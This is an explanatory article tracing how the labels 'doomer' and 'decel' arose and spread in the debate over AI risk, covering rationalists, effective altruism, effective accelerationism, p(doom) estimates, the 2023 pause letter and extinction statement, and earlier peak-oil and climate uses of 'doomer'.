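# "Decel" and "doomer" as labels for AI safety advocates: where they came from and how they spread

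## The people the labels were aimed at

"Doomer" and "decel" are usually hostile names for people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic, or who want to slow its development. In March 2024, supporters of a pro-technology movement were using "decel", short for "decelerationist", on social media to mock people who worried about AI. In September 2026, Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that David Sacks, an adviser on AI to President Donald Trump, had attributed alarm about the technology to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

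Most of the people called "decels" or "doomers" are AI safety advocates, who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI through research, policy or protest. They have no common organisation and disagree a good deal. They include university scientists, philosophers, bloggers, charity staff, and some of the executives who build the most powerful AI systems. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies where the public often sees two sides.

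### The movements

The phrase "AI safety" once referred to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. It now usually means the study of how to keep very capable AI systems from doing severe harm, and in particular how to "align" them, or make their aims match what people want. The field is best known for its concern with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A world in which people survive but have lost control of their affairs for good would also count. Safety advocates' concerns have since widened, and Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* lists job loss, child safety, engineered pandemics and the concentration of power in a few companies among them.

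Much of the early thinking came from the rationalists, the community around the online forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason clearly and correct for known biases in human judgement. In the 2010s, they were among the few who took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks). The central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose blog grew into the forum and who became the best-known advocate of stopping AI development altogether.

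Effective altruism (EA) is a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning. It began in Oxford philosophy circles with donations to people in extreme poverty, which remain a large part of its work. Over time its leading thinkers gave more weight to people not yet born, and since extinction would cancel all of those future lives, preventing it moved up their list. By 2019, as Justen tells it, they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century. Money followed. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had been sceptical of AI safety in its early years. It made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since moved more than $530 million to the cause. (Justen discloses that this funder also supports the journalism centre that employs him.)

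Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online pro-technology movement, begun in 2022, whose supporters want AI built as fast as possible. Its founding texts base this goal on physics. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists AI safety and effective altruism (EA) as the movement's chief adversaries and treats its name as a jab at EA. Supporters fear that governments will turn AI rules into instruments of control, and that large companies will use talk of safety to win regulations their smaller rivals cannot afford. They also argue that better technology would save lives, so a slowdown does harm even when the motives behind it are good.

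### A number for the worry

Safety advocates often express their worry as a p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The earliest use reported so far is in a May 2009 LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic. He was writing about the end of the world in general, not AI in particular, and wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). One suggested explanation was that fear is good marketing. The term stayed mostly among rationalists and AI researchers until 2023, when the release of OpenAI's model GPT-4 brought AI risk into the news.

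Opponents can apply the label "doomer" both to people who expect an AI catastrophe and to people who think one is unlikely but still worry about it, so a listener can't tell from the label how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. Suppose Anna's p(doom), the probability she gives to such a catastrophe, is 5%, and Ben's is 90%. Both might sign a petition to slow AI down, Ben because he expects disaster and Anna because she thinks even a 5% chance is too great a risk, although she expects things to go well. If the catastrophe meant the death of all eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of it would amount to 400 million deaths in expectation.

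The number also helps to predict how Anna and Ben would react to good news. Suppose a safety technique passes a difficult test, and that such a success is ten times as likely in a world heading for a good outcome as in one heading for catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each of them should divide the odds of catastrophe by ten. Anna's estimate drops from 5% to about 0.5%, and she may well take her name off the petition. Ben's drops from 90% to about 47%, which is still high enough to worry him.

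Anna is the more typical of the two. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 14.4% because a minority gave much higher estimates. Ben also has real counterparts, such as Yudkowsky, whose estimate is above 95%. At the other end, the AI scientist Yann LeCun has given an estimate of less than 0.01%.

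These figures are estimates, not measurements, and people who quote them often mean different things by "doom". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of human extinction from building it at only about 20%. Either number could be quoted as his p(doom). Some people give a probability assuming that someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), while others include the chance that nobody does. The time span also varies. A p(doom) is therefore only useful if readers know which outcome, assumptions and time span it covers, though even a loosely defined one is enough to distinguish Anna from Ben.

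### Two public texts of 2023

The wider public learned of these people mainly through two documents that appeared within ten weeks of each other. One was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute's founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Fortune (2023) described it as one of the most vocal organisations calling for more regulation of AI.

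In the letter, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. The reasons given included propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control over civilisation, as well as extinction. The institute wrote that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, it added that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

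The letter had more than 1,100 signatures within days, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and its page now shows 31,810. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the companies furthest ahead in selling AI, had not signed. Yudkowsky thought the request was far too small. In *TIME*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs, and he was prepared for a state to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike. By then, supporters of a six-month pause and supporters of an indefinite halt were appearing in the same news stories.

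The other document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence of 22 words, released by the San Francisco non-profit on 30 May. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause or propose a law. The organisers wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about, and to let experts who took them seriously see how many others did.

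The May statement, unlike the March letter, had the signatures of the company leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with executives from Microsoft. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and people who wrote standard textbooks in the field. Meta's leaders did not sign. A cynic could fairly point out that the May statement required nothing of its signatories, whereas the March letter would have obliged several of them to stop work. That difference is also the reason to treat the two texts separately. The May signatories accepted that extinction from AI is a risk worth serious effort, while the March letter asked for a particular remedy.

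### Forecast, policy and attitude

Someone who calls another person a doomer or a decel may be attributing to them a forecast (catastrophe is likely), a policy (AI development should slow down) or an attitude (dislike of technology). Taken literally, "doomer" fits the forecast and "decel" fits the policy. In practice, each word tends to imply the other meanings too, and the attitude is the insulting part. The three often go together, since a person who expects disaster has an obvious reason to want more time, but it is also fairly common for someone to have one without the others.

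For years, Amodei worried about AI without supporting policy to match. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, while running Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI in the world. According to Justen, Anthropic's sympathisers argue that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary safety research, press its rivals into better commitments and warn governments when something goes wrong. Many of Yudkowsky's allies call this hypocrisy. Both sides agree that the danger is grave but disagree about what to do.

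Some people support the policy without sharing the forecast. Anna, at 5%, is one example. AI ethics critics, who stress present harms such as bias and labour abuse, also favour regulation, but Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* observes that they tend to think the speed of AI progress has been overstated.

Dislike of technology fits these advocates least of all. Justen describes the typical safety advocate as generally pro-technology and fond of riding in Waymo's driverless taxis. He is close to the people he describes, so his account isn't enough on its own, but the record supports it. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that the provisional meaning of life was "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible", the Singularity being the moment when smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world. He changed his mind about the danger later. The March letter ends with the hope of a long "AI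 summer" in which society enjoys the benefits of the systems it already has.

By September 2026 the mismatch between the labels and the people they were aimed at was obvious. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a general slowdown. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) gives a narrower account, in which Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed finding ways of "pacing" development at the frontier. It adds that more than 1,000 laboratory employees had backed the same idea in July. Accelerationists suspect such companies of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. They may be right about some of them, but wanting to protect a market is not evidence that a company dislikes AI.

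People who use the labels have a reasonable answer to some of this. A patient who dies waiting for a drug that AI would have found is harmed by the delay even if the person who caused it loves driverless taxis. If "decel" means only "someone who wants AI development to go more slowly", it accurately describes anyone who sincerely signed the March letter, whatever they feel about technology. But people misuse the word when they treat a signature as proof that the signer dislikes technology, or when they apply it to someone who signed only in May. Similarly, "doomer" describes Ben well enough but misdescribes Anna.

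### Names that other people choose

Outsiders gave AI safety advocates the names "doomer" and "decel", whereas "effective altruism" and "effective accelerationism" were adopted by their own supporters. Names given by outsiders are common in politics and religion and need not stay hostile. "Quaker", for example, began as mockery of a sect whose members called themselves Friends.

Outsiders apply the label "doomer", so the group has no formal membership. A speaker may mean Yudkowsky alone or everyone who has ever asked for a safety test. The tone also varies. Sacks used "doomer" as an accusation, but a year earlier New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) had carried an NPR report that used "AI Doomers", in quotation marks, as shorthand for people who wanted to slow or stop AI development. The label fits Nate Soares, who was featured in the report and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,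 fairly well.

Members of a group can also adopt an insulting name for themselves, as the Quakers eventually did. This is called reclaiming, and it may weaken the insult, because it is hard to hurt people with a name they already use for themselves. Reclaiming works best when the name has no factual content, but "doomer" has some. If Anna called herself a doomer, strangers would reasonably conclude that she expects a catastrophe, when she thinks the chance of one is 5%.

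## How "doomer" passed from peak oil and internet memes to AI

People had been using "doomer" for at least fourteen years when they began to apply it to AI. It had already referred to people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, a cartoon of a depressed young man, and people who thought it was too late to stop climate change. Some of the connotations it gained from these uses fit AI safety advocates poorly.

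### The peak-oil forums

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to fall. In the mid-2000s, people who thought that point was near met on internet forums to discuss the collapse they expected to follow, and some called themselves doomers. Toronto's *Globe and Mail* reported on them on 7 March 2008, so the word was in use by then.

These doomers were making a prediction, and many of them acted on it. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, encouraged readers of his website to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes and think about not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice, told his fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude". Other forum members were resigned. The label therefore indicated what someone expected, but very little about what he planned to do.

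Outsiders were using "doomer" as an insult by 2014, four years before the cartoon that made the word famous. That April, *The New York Times Magazine* profiled Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer whose Dark Mountain Project questioned the idea of progress, and reported that critics called him and his sympathisers "doomers" and "nihilists".

### The cartoon of 2018

4chan is an anonymous message board whose users like to mock other groups with variations on Wojak, a plain line drawing of a sad, bald man. By 2018 they were giving these characters names that rhymed with "boomer", the nickname for people born in the two decades after the Second World War. The doomer appeared on 4chan's /r9k/ board in September 2018. He is in his twenties, wears a dark beanie, smokes, and has "simply stopped trying". In February 2020 Kaitlyn Tiffany wrote in *The Atlantic* that such men have given up on friendship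 and enjoy nothing, because they know the world is coming to an end.

The character appealed to people who felt like him and to people who laughed at him. YouTube users made playlists of slowed-down post-punk inspired by him, which found a large audience during the Covid-19 lockdowns. A female counterpart, "doomer girl", appeared on 4chan in January 2020, and women on Tumblr soon adopted her for their own jokes.

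The cartoon doomer still expects collapse, but that expectation is almost incidental to the character. The reason for his despair could be climate change, peak oil or the opioid epidemic in his home town. His defining traits are despair and the passivity that comes with it, neither of which would have described Chefurka or Lisle.

The rhyme with "boomer" also changed the word. "OK boomer" lets a speaker dismiss an older person without answering their argument, and "doomer" can be used to dismiss people in the same way. People in the AI debate kept making variants. In 2023 a LessWrong writer reported hearing "Foomer", presumably from "foom", slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities.

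It is unclear whether 4chan's users took "doomer" from the peak-oil forums. Anyone who knows the words "doom" and "boomer" could invent it, so the two uses may have separate origins. But anyone who picked up the word after 2018 could have seen it used both for people who forecast disaster and for the cartoon character.

### Climate doomers

The word reached general readers through the climate debate. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that people should stop pretending they could still avert a climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay spread the term. The essay was also very popular in Facebook groups such as Near Term Human Extinction Support Group. By March 2020 the BBC was writing about "self-described 'climate doomers'". The closest thing they had to a manifesto was *Deep Adaptation*, a paper by Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability. Bendell claimed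 that civilisation would soon and unavoidably break down, and that people should prepare to live with it. Readers had downloaded the paper more than half a million times.

The best-known attack on Bendell came from Michael Mann, a climate scientist who has long warned about global warming. Mann agreed that the danger was serious but called the paper "pseudo-scientific nonsense". He said its "doomist framing" would lead to the same inaction as outright denial, because people who hear that it's too late have no reason to cut emissions.

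People worried about climate change can use "doomer" for someone who has given up, whereas speakers in the AI debate often use it for anyone who is worried at all. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry in an online guide to AI risk by specialists and volunteers, notes that the fatalistic meaning is common in discussions of climate change but that few people are fatalistic about AI. Readers who know the word from climate news are therefore likely to assume that AI doomers think nothing can be done.

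### "Death with Dignity"

A post by Yudkowsky did much to encourage that assumption. On 1 April 2022 he announced on LessWrong that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit where he works, had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, and that since survival was unattainable, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Readers who stopped at this summary would have come away with an impression close to the 4chan cartoon.

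Further down, Yudkowsky defined dignity as an improvement in humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:999 to 1:499, and so adds about one bit of dignity. Raising the chance from 50% to 67% also adds about one bit, because the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, although the increase in probability is more than 160 times as large.

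The definition gives people who think the chance of survival is tiny a way to feel that their work still counts. In the comments, Yudkowsky described dignity as a short-term goal and the actual probability of survival as the long-term one. In one of the post's questions and answers, an imaginary reader asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. His reply begins "Don't be ridiculous." In other answers, he advises against wailing in the streets, lying to keep people calm, and breaking ethical rules in desperation.

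Still, readers had some reason to take the post as a surrender. Yudkowsky said that he had burned himself out to some degree and was now taking time partly off and trying a little less hard. The April 1 date added to the confusion. His imaginary reader finally asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and he replies "Why, of course!" before telling the reader to work out what is true. His colleague Rob Bensinger later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. Bensinger wrote that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. Its researchers also didn't all share Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The five who had answered a survey the year before put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

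Many LessWrong readers disliked the post, including some who agreed with much of it. One said the slogan was, on an emotional level, "tantamount to giving up". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, another forum member accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that the log odds were the right thing to maximise, but found the framing "demotivating and depressing". The "outs" in the title are cards that could still save a losing hand.

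The post seems to have drawn some readers into alignment work and put others off. A computer science student at MIT wrote that it had persuaded two of three friends not to work on alignment. Another commenter, who had talked with newcomers to the field, would not have been surprised if most of the people who joined in the following year had done so mainly because of the post. Several had told this commenter that they hadn't realised how bad things looked, or had assumed that MIRI was handling the problem. Both reports are anecdotal, but the second describes people who responded to a very gloomy forecast by starting work on the problem.

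### The first uses for AI

The earliest uses of words related to "doomer" for AI safety advocates that can be roughly dated are in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. One commenter was disappointed that he would "resort to doomposting". Another warned against "ineffective doomerism", meaning living in the same illusions as before with "and we die" added at the end. A third described people for whom the stakes of a project are too high "for doomerism to be entertained". If these comments date from April 2022, as their place in the conversation suggests, forum members were using the words among themselves almost a year before AI risk became front-page news. All three commenters used them to describe an attitude, not everyone with a high p(doom).

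The post was probably more an occasion for using the word than its source. "Doom" was already a common word on LessWrong, as "p(doom)" shows, and users could have got from there to "doomer" without outside influence. But "doomposting" is general internet slang for gloomy posting. LessWrong's own vocabulary and wider internet slang may both have played a part from the start, and the early comments don't provide a way to separate them.

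The meaning was still unsettled some months later. Another LessWrong exchange probably dates from late 2022, because a participant cites a paper published that November as new. In it, one member argued about whether "doomerism" was a good mindset and treated it as a belief that certain goals are impossible, the fatalistic meaning familiar from the climate debate.

The first firmly dated headline to use "doomer" in the AI debate was a friendly use, in Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. Alexander, a blogger whom many rationalists read, published it on 13 March 2023, nine days before the Future of Life Institute's open letter. He listed estimates of AI risk by people who were all concerned about it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2%, the average person working on alignment about 30%, and Yudkowsky apparently more than 90%. Alexander treated "doomer"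 as a matter of degree, so he could be one to some extent and still disagree with Yudkowsky. He evidently expected readers to know the word without an explanation.

Hostile headlines followed within weeks. In spring 2023, the technology-policy blog Techdirt published *The AI Doomers' Playbook* under the mock department name "don't-be-a-doomer". *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complained that newspapers had moved from tabloid stories about psychotic chatbots to serious scaremongering, citing a *New York Times* essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors. Harari doesn't belong to the LessWrong circle, so by then the label had spread beyond the people who argued about it in 2022.

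Another critic thought the technology itself was overrated. *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism*, a blog post scheduled for 6 June 2023, calls language models "spicy autocomplete". It casts suspicion on the people involved, describing them as a group with peculiar ways of thinking and a habit of falling for the same bad ideas. It uses "doomerism" to mean the outlook of a particular subculture, and implies that readers who know the subculture should discount its forecasts.

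Later critics explicitly linked AI doomers to earlier ones. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor places "AI Doomers" last in a series of groups that predicted apocalypse, after those who warned of aerial bombing, nuclear war, resource depletion and global warming. He argues that the public gives each predicted apocalypse twenty or thirty years before losing interest. He also says that careful thinkers attach conditions to their forecasts, which activists and journalists then drop.

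That history gives the word some of its force, since people who call someone a doomer also imply that doomers have always been wrong. This is partly fair, because several of the disasters on Landau-Taylor's list, such as the mass famines forecast for the 1970s, did not happen, and plenty of people would have survived to record them if they had. The record is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction. Landau-Taylor says that each forecast needs to be judged on its own technical merits.

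### Twitter and Berkeley

By 2023 people were encountering the word through at least two routes. One was Twitter, where it was mostly an insult. In a LessWrong thread that year about whether to stop saying "doomer", the opening post included screenshots of hostile tweets. One commenter, who knew the word only from Twitter, had the impression that people who rejected the idea of AI risk used it to disparage those who accepted it. The same commenter also recalled name-calling by a safety advocate, whose meme about "AI Risk Deniers" had infuriated one sceptic, though a search for the meme did not find it.

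The word also spread through the safety movement's own offices. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that it was "quite commonly used" at Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, at Open Philanthropy, and in neighbouring circles. He said people there often used it to describe a real cluster of views, not as a slur. The opening post's author was writing largely for them and admitted to perhaps having used the word a few times. The Twitter commenter was surprised that anyone said it in person.

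Habryka was well placed to know, and he had no obvious reason to invent a habit that some of his readers found embarrassing. But he was giving his own impression, without a count or a starting date. His comment is good evidence that insiders were using "doomer" neutrally in 2023, but it doesn't show that they did so before people on Twitter, and some of them may have picked it up there. Others on the forum hadn't noticed the habit, and one doubted that anyone called themselves a doomer. Someone replied that people did, as shorthand when space was tight or to reclaim the word, usually in answer to someone who had used it with contempt.

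### Did effective accelerationists start it?

People often attribute the "doomer" label to effective accelerationists. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* attributes "AI Doomers" more broadly to the group's "rhetorical opponents". According to the essay, it is the only name for the group that most people understand, and many of the people it refers to find it somewhat offensive.

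Effective accelerationists did not coin the word "doomer". Peak-oil forecasters were calling themselves doomers by 2008, and effective accelerationism began only in 2022. Accelerationists could still have coined the phrase "AI doomer" as an insult, perhaps on Twitter. The dated texts don't settle that question, but nothing in them points to accelerationists in particular. The commenters of April 2022 were LessWrong members criticising a mood on their own forum, and Alexander shared the worry he was writing about. "Doomer" had been in headlines for almost three months when the investor Marc Andreessen published his essay against AI alarm in June 2023.

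Some people who use "doomer" as an insult want the opposite of what accelerationists want. In Salon in 2024, a critic of the race to build human-level AI accused "the AI doomer camp" of starting that race by popularising the idea of human-level AI and then going to work for the leading companies. Effective accelerationists took up an existing insult, which already suggested gloom and failed prophecy, and helped make it popular.

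### One word, several claims

"Doomer" has many sources, and people mean different things by it. The person who started the 2023 thread had assumed it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party what they meant by it. Some included anyone who thought AI risk was worth worrying about, even at 5%. Others meant a specific circle of researchers around MIRI. A commenter on the thread used the word for a set of beliefs: catastrophe is likely, AI will become dangerous before it has had much effect on the world, and the most powerful systems will be highly rational agents. By that definition, someone who is 90% sure that people will lose control to AI gradually, over decades, is not a doomer.

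AISafety.info distinguishes three views that can earn a person the name:

- AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifices to prevent it. Many AI researchers and heads of AI companies hold this view.
- Extinction is highly probable, but still worth trying to avoid. This is the position of Yudkowsky and others at MIRI.
- Extinction is inevitable, and trying to prevent it is pointless. Hardly anyone in the AI debate believes this.

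The entry also lists looser uses. People occasionally call someone a "doomer" for expecting AI to put artists out of work, or even for thinking AI will never amount to much. Outside the AI debate, the word can mean anyone gloomy about technology or the future in general.

Whether "doomers run some of the leading AI companies" is true depends on what "doomer" means. If doomers are people who find extinction plausible enough to act on, it is true, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. If doomers think extinction is highly probable, it is false of Amodei, whose estimate was 25%, and signing the statement doesn't show that the other two think so. If doomers think prevention is pointless, it is false of all three, who asked the world to make prevention a priority. If doomers expect AI to stay weak, it is clearly false, since these executives have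 raised large sums on the assumption that AI will become powerful.

Switching between these meanings can make a bad argument look sound. For example, someone might argue that Yoshua Bengio sees no point in trying because he is a doomer and doomers see no point in trying. The claim about doomers is true only of people who think extinction is inevitable, but Bengio is a doomer only if the word covers everyone who takes the risk seriously. The conclusion is false, since Bengio signed the same statement as the executives.

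Human Progress, a website that argues the world is getting better, makes much the same mistake about Yudkowsky. It pairs him with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrongly predicted mass famine in the 1970s, and calls both men "fatalists" for whom there is nothing to do but wait for death. Their forecasts are comparably gloomy, but Yudkowsky rejected such waiting in the same post in which he called survival unattainable, and a year later he called for a halt in *TIME*.

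## How "decel" was formed

Effective accelerationists seem to have coined "decel", at least as a name for people who worry about AI, whereas they adopted "doomer" from others. The earliest known dated use of "decel" in this sense is from March 2023, by one of the movement's founders. The word is short for "decelerationist", an older and rarer term for people who had little in common with AI safety advocates.

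### The older word

The verb "decelerate" dates to 1899, according to Merriam-Webster. "Decelerationist" came much later and never became common. Wiktionary's entry for it quotes two books. In *Occupy Time* (2014), Jason M. Adams used it for followers of E. F. Schumacher, the economist who wrote *Small Is Beautiful*, and Kirkpatrick Sale, an American critic of industrial technology. These followers hoped to slow down technology and the economy through local democracy, and expected national and global structures to become irrelevant as a result. In 2022 the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner mocked decelerationists for having a utopian fantasy in which everyone makes pottery in Tuscany all the time.

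Sorgner's tone is close to that of the later insult. Adams's decelerationists, however, wanted communities to run their own affairs, while accelerationists accuse the people now known as decels of wanting central control over everyone.

The founders of effective accelerationism may never have seen either book, and anyone who knew the word "accelerationism" could have formed its opposite. The word was already familiar on Twitter as the name for a family of theories about speeding up capitalism and technological change, most derived from the British philosopher Nick Land. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* lists earlier camps called "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc" (short for "unconditional").

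### Late nights on Twitter

Effective accelerationism grew out of live audio chats on Twitter. Its best-known founder, then known only as Beff Jezos, is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In a conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, he and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, recalled talking at three or four in the morning to an audience of five or ten, sometimes twenty (listener's transcript, diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023).

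In what must have been January 2022, the group discussed, among other things, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In bayeslord's admittedly loose paraphrase, Bostrom recommended global surveillance, predictive policing and a world government to keep civilisation stable. Bostrom had argued only that such measures might be necessary if some future invention made mass destruction easy. The paper unsettled bayeslord, particularly because people sympathetic to such ideas seemed to be gaining money and influence. From the start, the group associated caution about technology with central control.

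A friend known as Zesty or swarthy came up with the name, partly to troll effective altruists, Jezos recalled. On 31 May 2022, swarthy published a newsletter defining effective accelerationism and distinguishing it from effective altruism and right accelerationism. According to Know Your Meme, three Twitter accounts took credit that day and the next for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". Jezos later admitted to The New Atlantis that his announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious post.

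The newsletter was more earnest. Newsio's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate*, a copy of a December 2023 article by the American broadcaster CNBC, quotes the newsletter's claim that only a lack of will stands between humanity and abundance for everyone alive. The newsletter also predicted that "technocapital", meaning technology and markets working as a single process, could create new forms of consciousness.

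### The argument of the *Notes*

On 10 July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points they said they had put together quickly. It is the best early statement of why they thought slowing down was a mistake.

Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter exposed to a source of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and dissipate the energy well, a process he named dissipative adaptation. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it to entropy (roughly, disorder). In their account, life replicates and evolves because living things are good at this and more copies of them can do more of it. They argue that intelligence speeds up the process because it lets an organism spot useful patterns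 in its surroundings without waiting for evolution.

Jezos and bayeslord then extend the idea to organisations. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many people, which compete for resources much as animals do. In a capitalist economy, they argue, resources tend to flow to those useful to civilisation as a whole. They therefore regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that finds unused energy and uses it for growth.

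This process needs variety, because selection can't improve a population whose members are all alike. They cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose two kinds of company start out equal in total size. Each year one kind stays the same size and the other triples, so the average growth factor is 2 at first. After a year the fast-growing kind makes up three-quarters of the total, and the average growth factor has risen to 2.5. The increase of 0.5 is the initial variance of the growth factors (1) divided by their mean (2). If both kinds had doubled instead, the variance would have been zero and the average would have stayed at 2.

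The last step in the argument is that central control fails. Regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system and never have complete information about it. Jezos and bayeslord think even total surveillance would not solve this, because regulators would still have to reduce what they saw to models a human can understand. Corruption at the top of a hierarchy affects everything below it. Controllers also prefer uniformity because it is easier to control, so they remove the variety that lets a society adapt.

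If all this is right, slowing AI down is about the worst policy available. Somebody would have to impose the slowdown from above, with poor information, and it would reduce the variety that civilisation needs to correct its mistakes. It would also oppose the process that Jezos and bayeslord tell readers to serve in the *Notes*, which they call the "will of the universe". They also don't share the usual reason for caution, since they have "no particular allegiance" to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. They expect that consciousness will have to move to non-biological forms to spread to the stars.

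The case against central control is the strongest part, and it doesn't need the physics. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point in the 1940s, arguing that no planner could gather all the knowledge scattered among the people in an economy. The physics is much weaker. The *Notes* rely on the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards. The theorem helps explain why a broken egg doesn't put itself back together, but it doesn't rank all possible futures by how much energy they use.

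A reader commenting under the *Notes* objected that even if the universe did favour some futures, people would still have to decide whether to help them along. The reader imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nutrients to the ecosystem.

The example of the two kinds of company also shows where AI safety advocates would disagree. The slow companies fall behind without harming the fast ones. Variety is useful when failures are separate and someone survives to learn from them, but if one laboratory's failed experiment could kill everybody, more varied experiments also bring more chances of that happening. In the conversation with Andreessen, Jezos conceded that more variance brought "more potential for downside, sure", but said that it brought more potential for upside too. That answer is sensible for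 most technologies, but whether it works for AI depends on whether the worst outcome is a setback or extinction, which Fisher's theorem cannot settle.

Near the end of the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord offer some counterpoints to "proponents of deceleration and AGI [artificial general intelligence] alarmists". They already had a theory of what was wrong with these opponents, but in this text they don't use "decel", "doomer" or any other short name for them.

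### The first recorded "decels"

The founders of effective accelerationism were using "decel" by 3 March 2023, the date of the transcript of their conversation with Andreessen. Jezos said he had designed the movement as a dose of positivity because there was so much gloom, and added, "we call it 'decel psyop'". "Psyop" is short for psychological operation, a military term for manipulating what people believe. The phrase "we call it" suggests that the founders had been using the word among themselves for some time, and it may well appear in earlier tweets or unrecorded chats.

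The date seems right, because one speaker mentions that an AI model's weights had gone onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent "today", and Meta's LLaMA leaked that way in early March 2023. The exact wording is less certain, because a listener typed up the conversation and made mistakes. For example, he has Jezos saying that decels want to "kill the variants", where Jezos presumably said "variance". But he is unlikely to have misheard "decels", since he recorded it several times and from two speakers.

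Both speakers used "decel" to mean more than someone who wants to go slower. Jezos said that decels want "top down control", and that slowing things down and seeking control "are the same goal". Amjad described them as typically rich people, fairly isolated from society, who stop others from sharing information and building things. This goes further than the *Notes*, in which Jezos and bayeslord had argued that slowing technology requires control. That argument is plausible, since a moratorium needs someone to enforce it. But it doesn't follow that people who want a moratorium want control for its own sake, just as a parent who campaigns for a lower speed limit outside a school needn't want to command the police who enforce it.

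It was also hard to tell who the decels were. In the same conversation, Jezos praised Elon Musk as a man who wanted "to accelerate to the stars". Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, which is dated nineteen days after that conversation.

In another conversation on 12 March, recorded in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), Jezos explained why he mocked his opponents. He believed that fear of AI was harming people, that some had become depressed or suicidal after joining the communities that discussed it, and that ridiculing a frightening idea could calm people down. He also saw his side as the underdogs, a few anonymous engineers facing a movement that executives at very large companies listened to.

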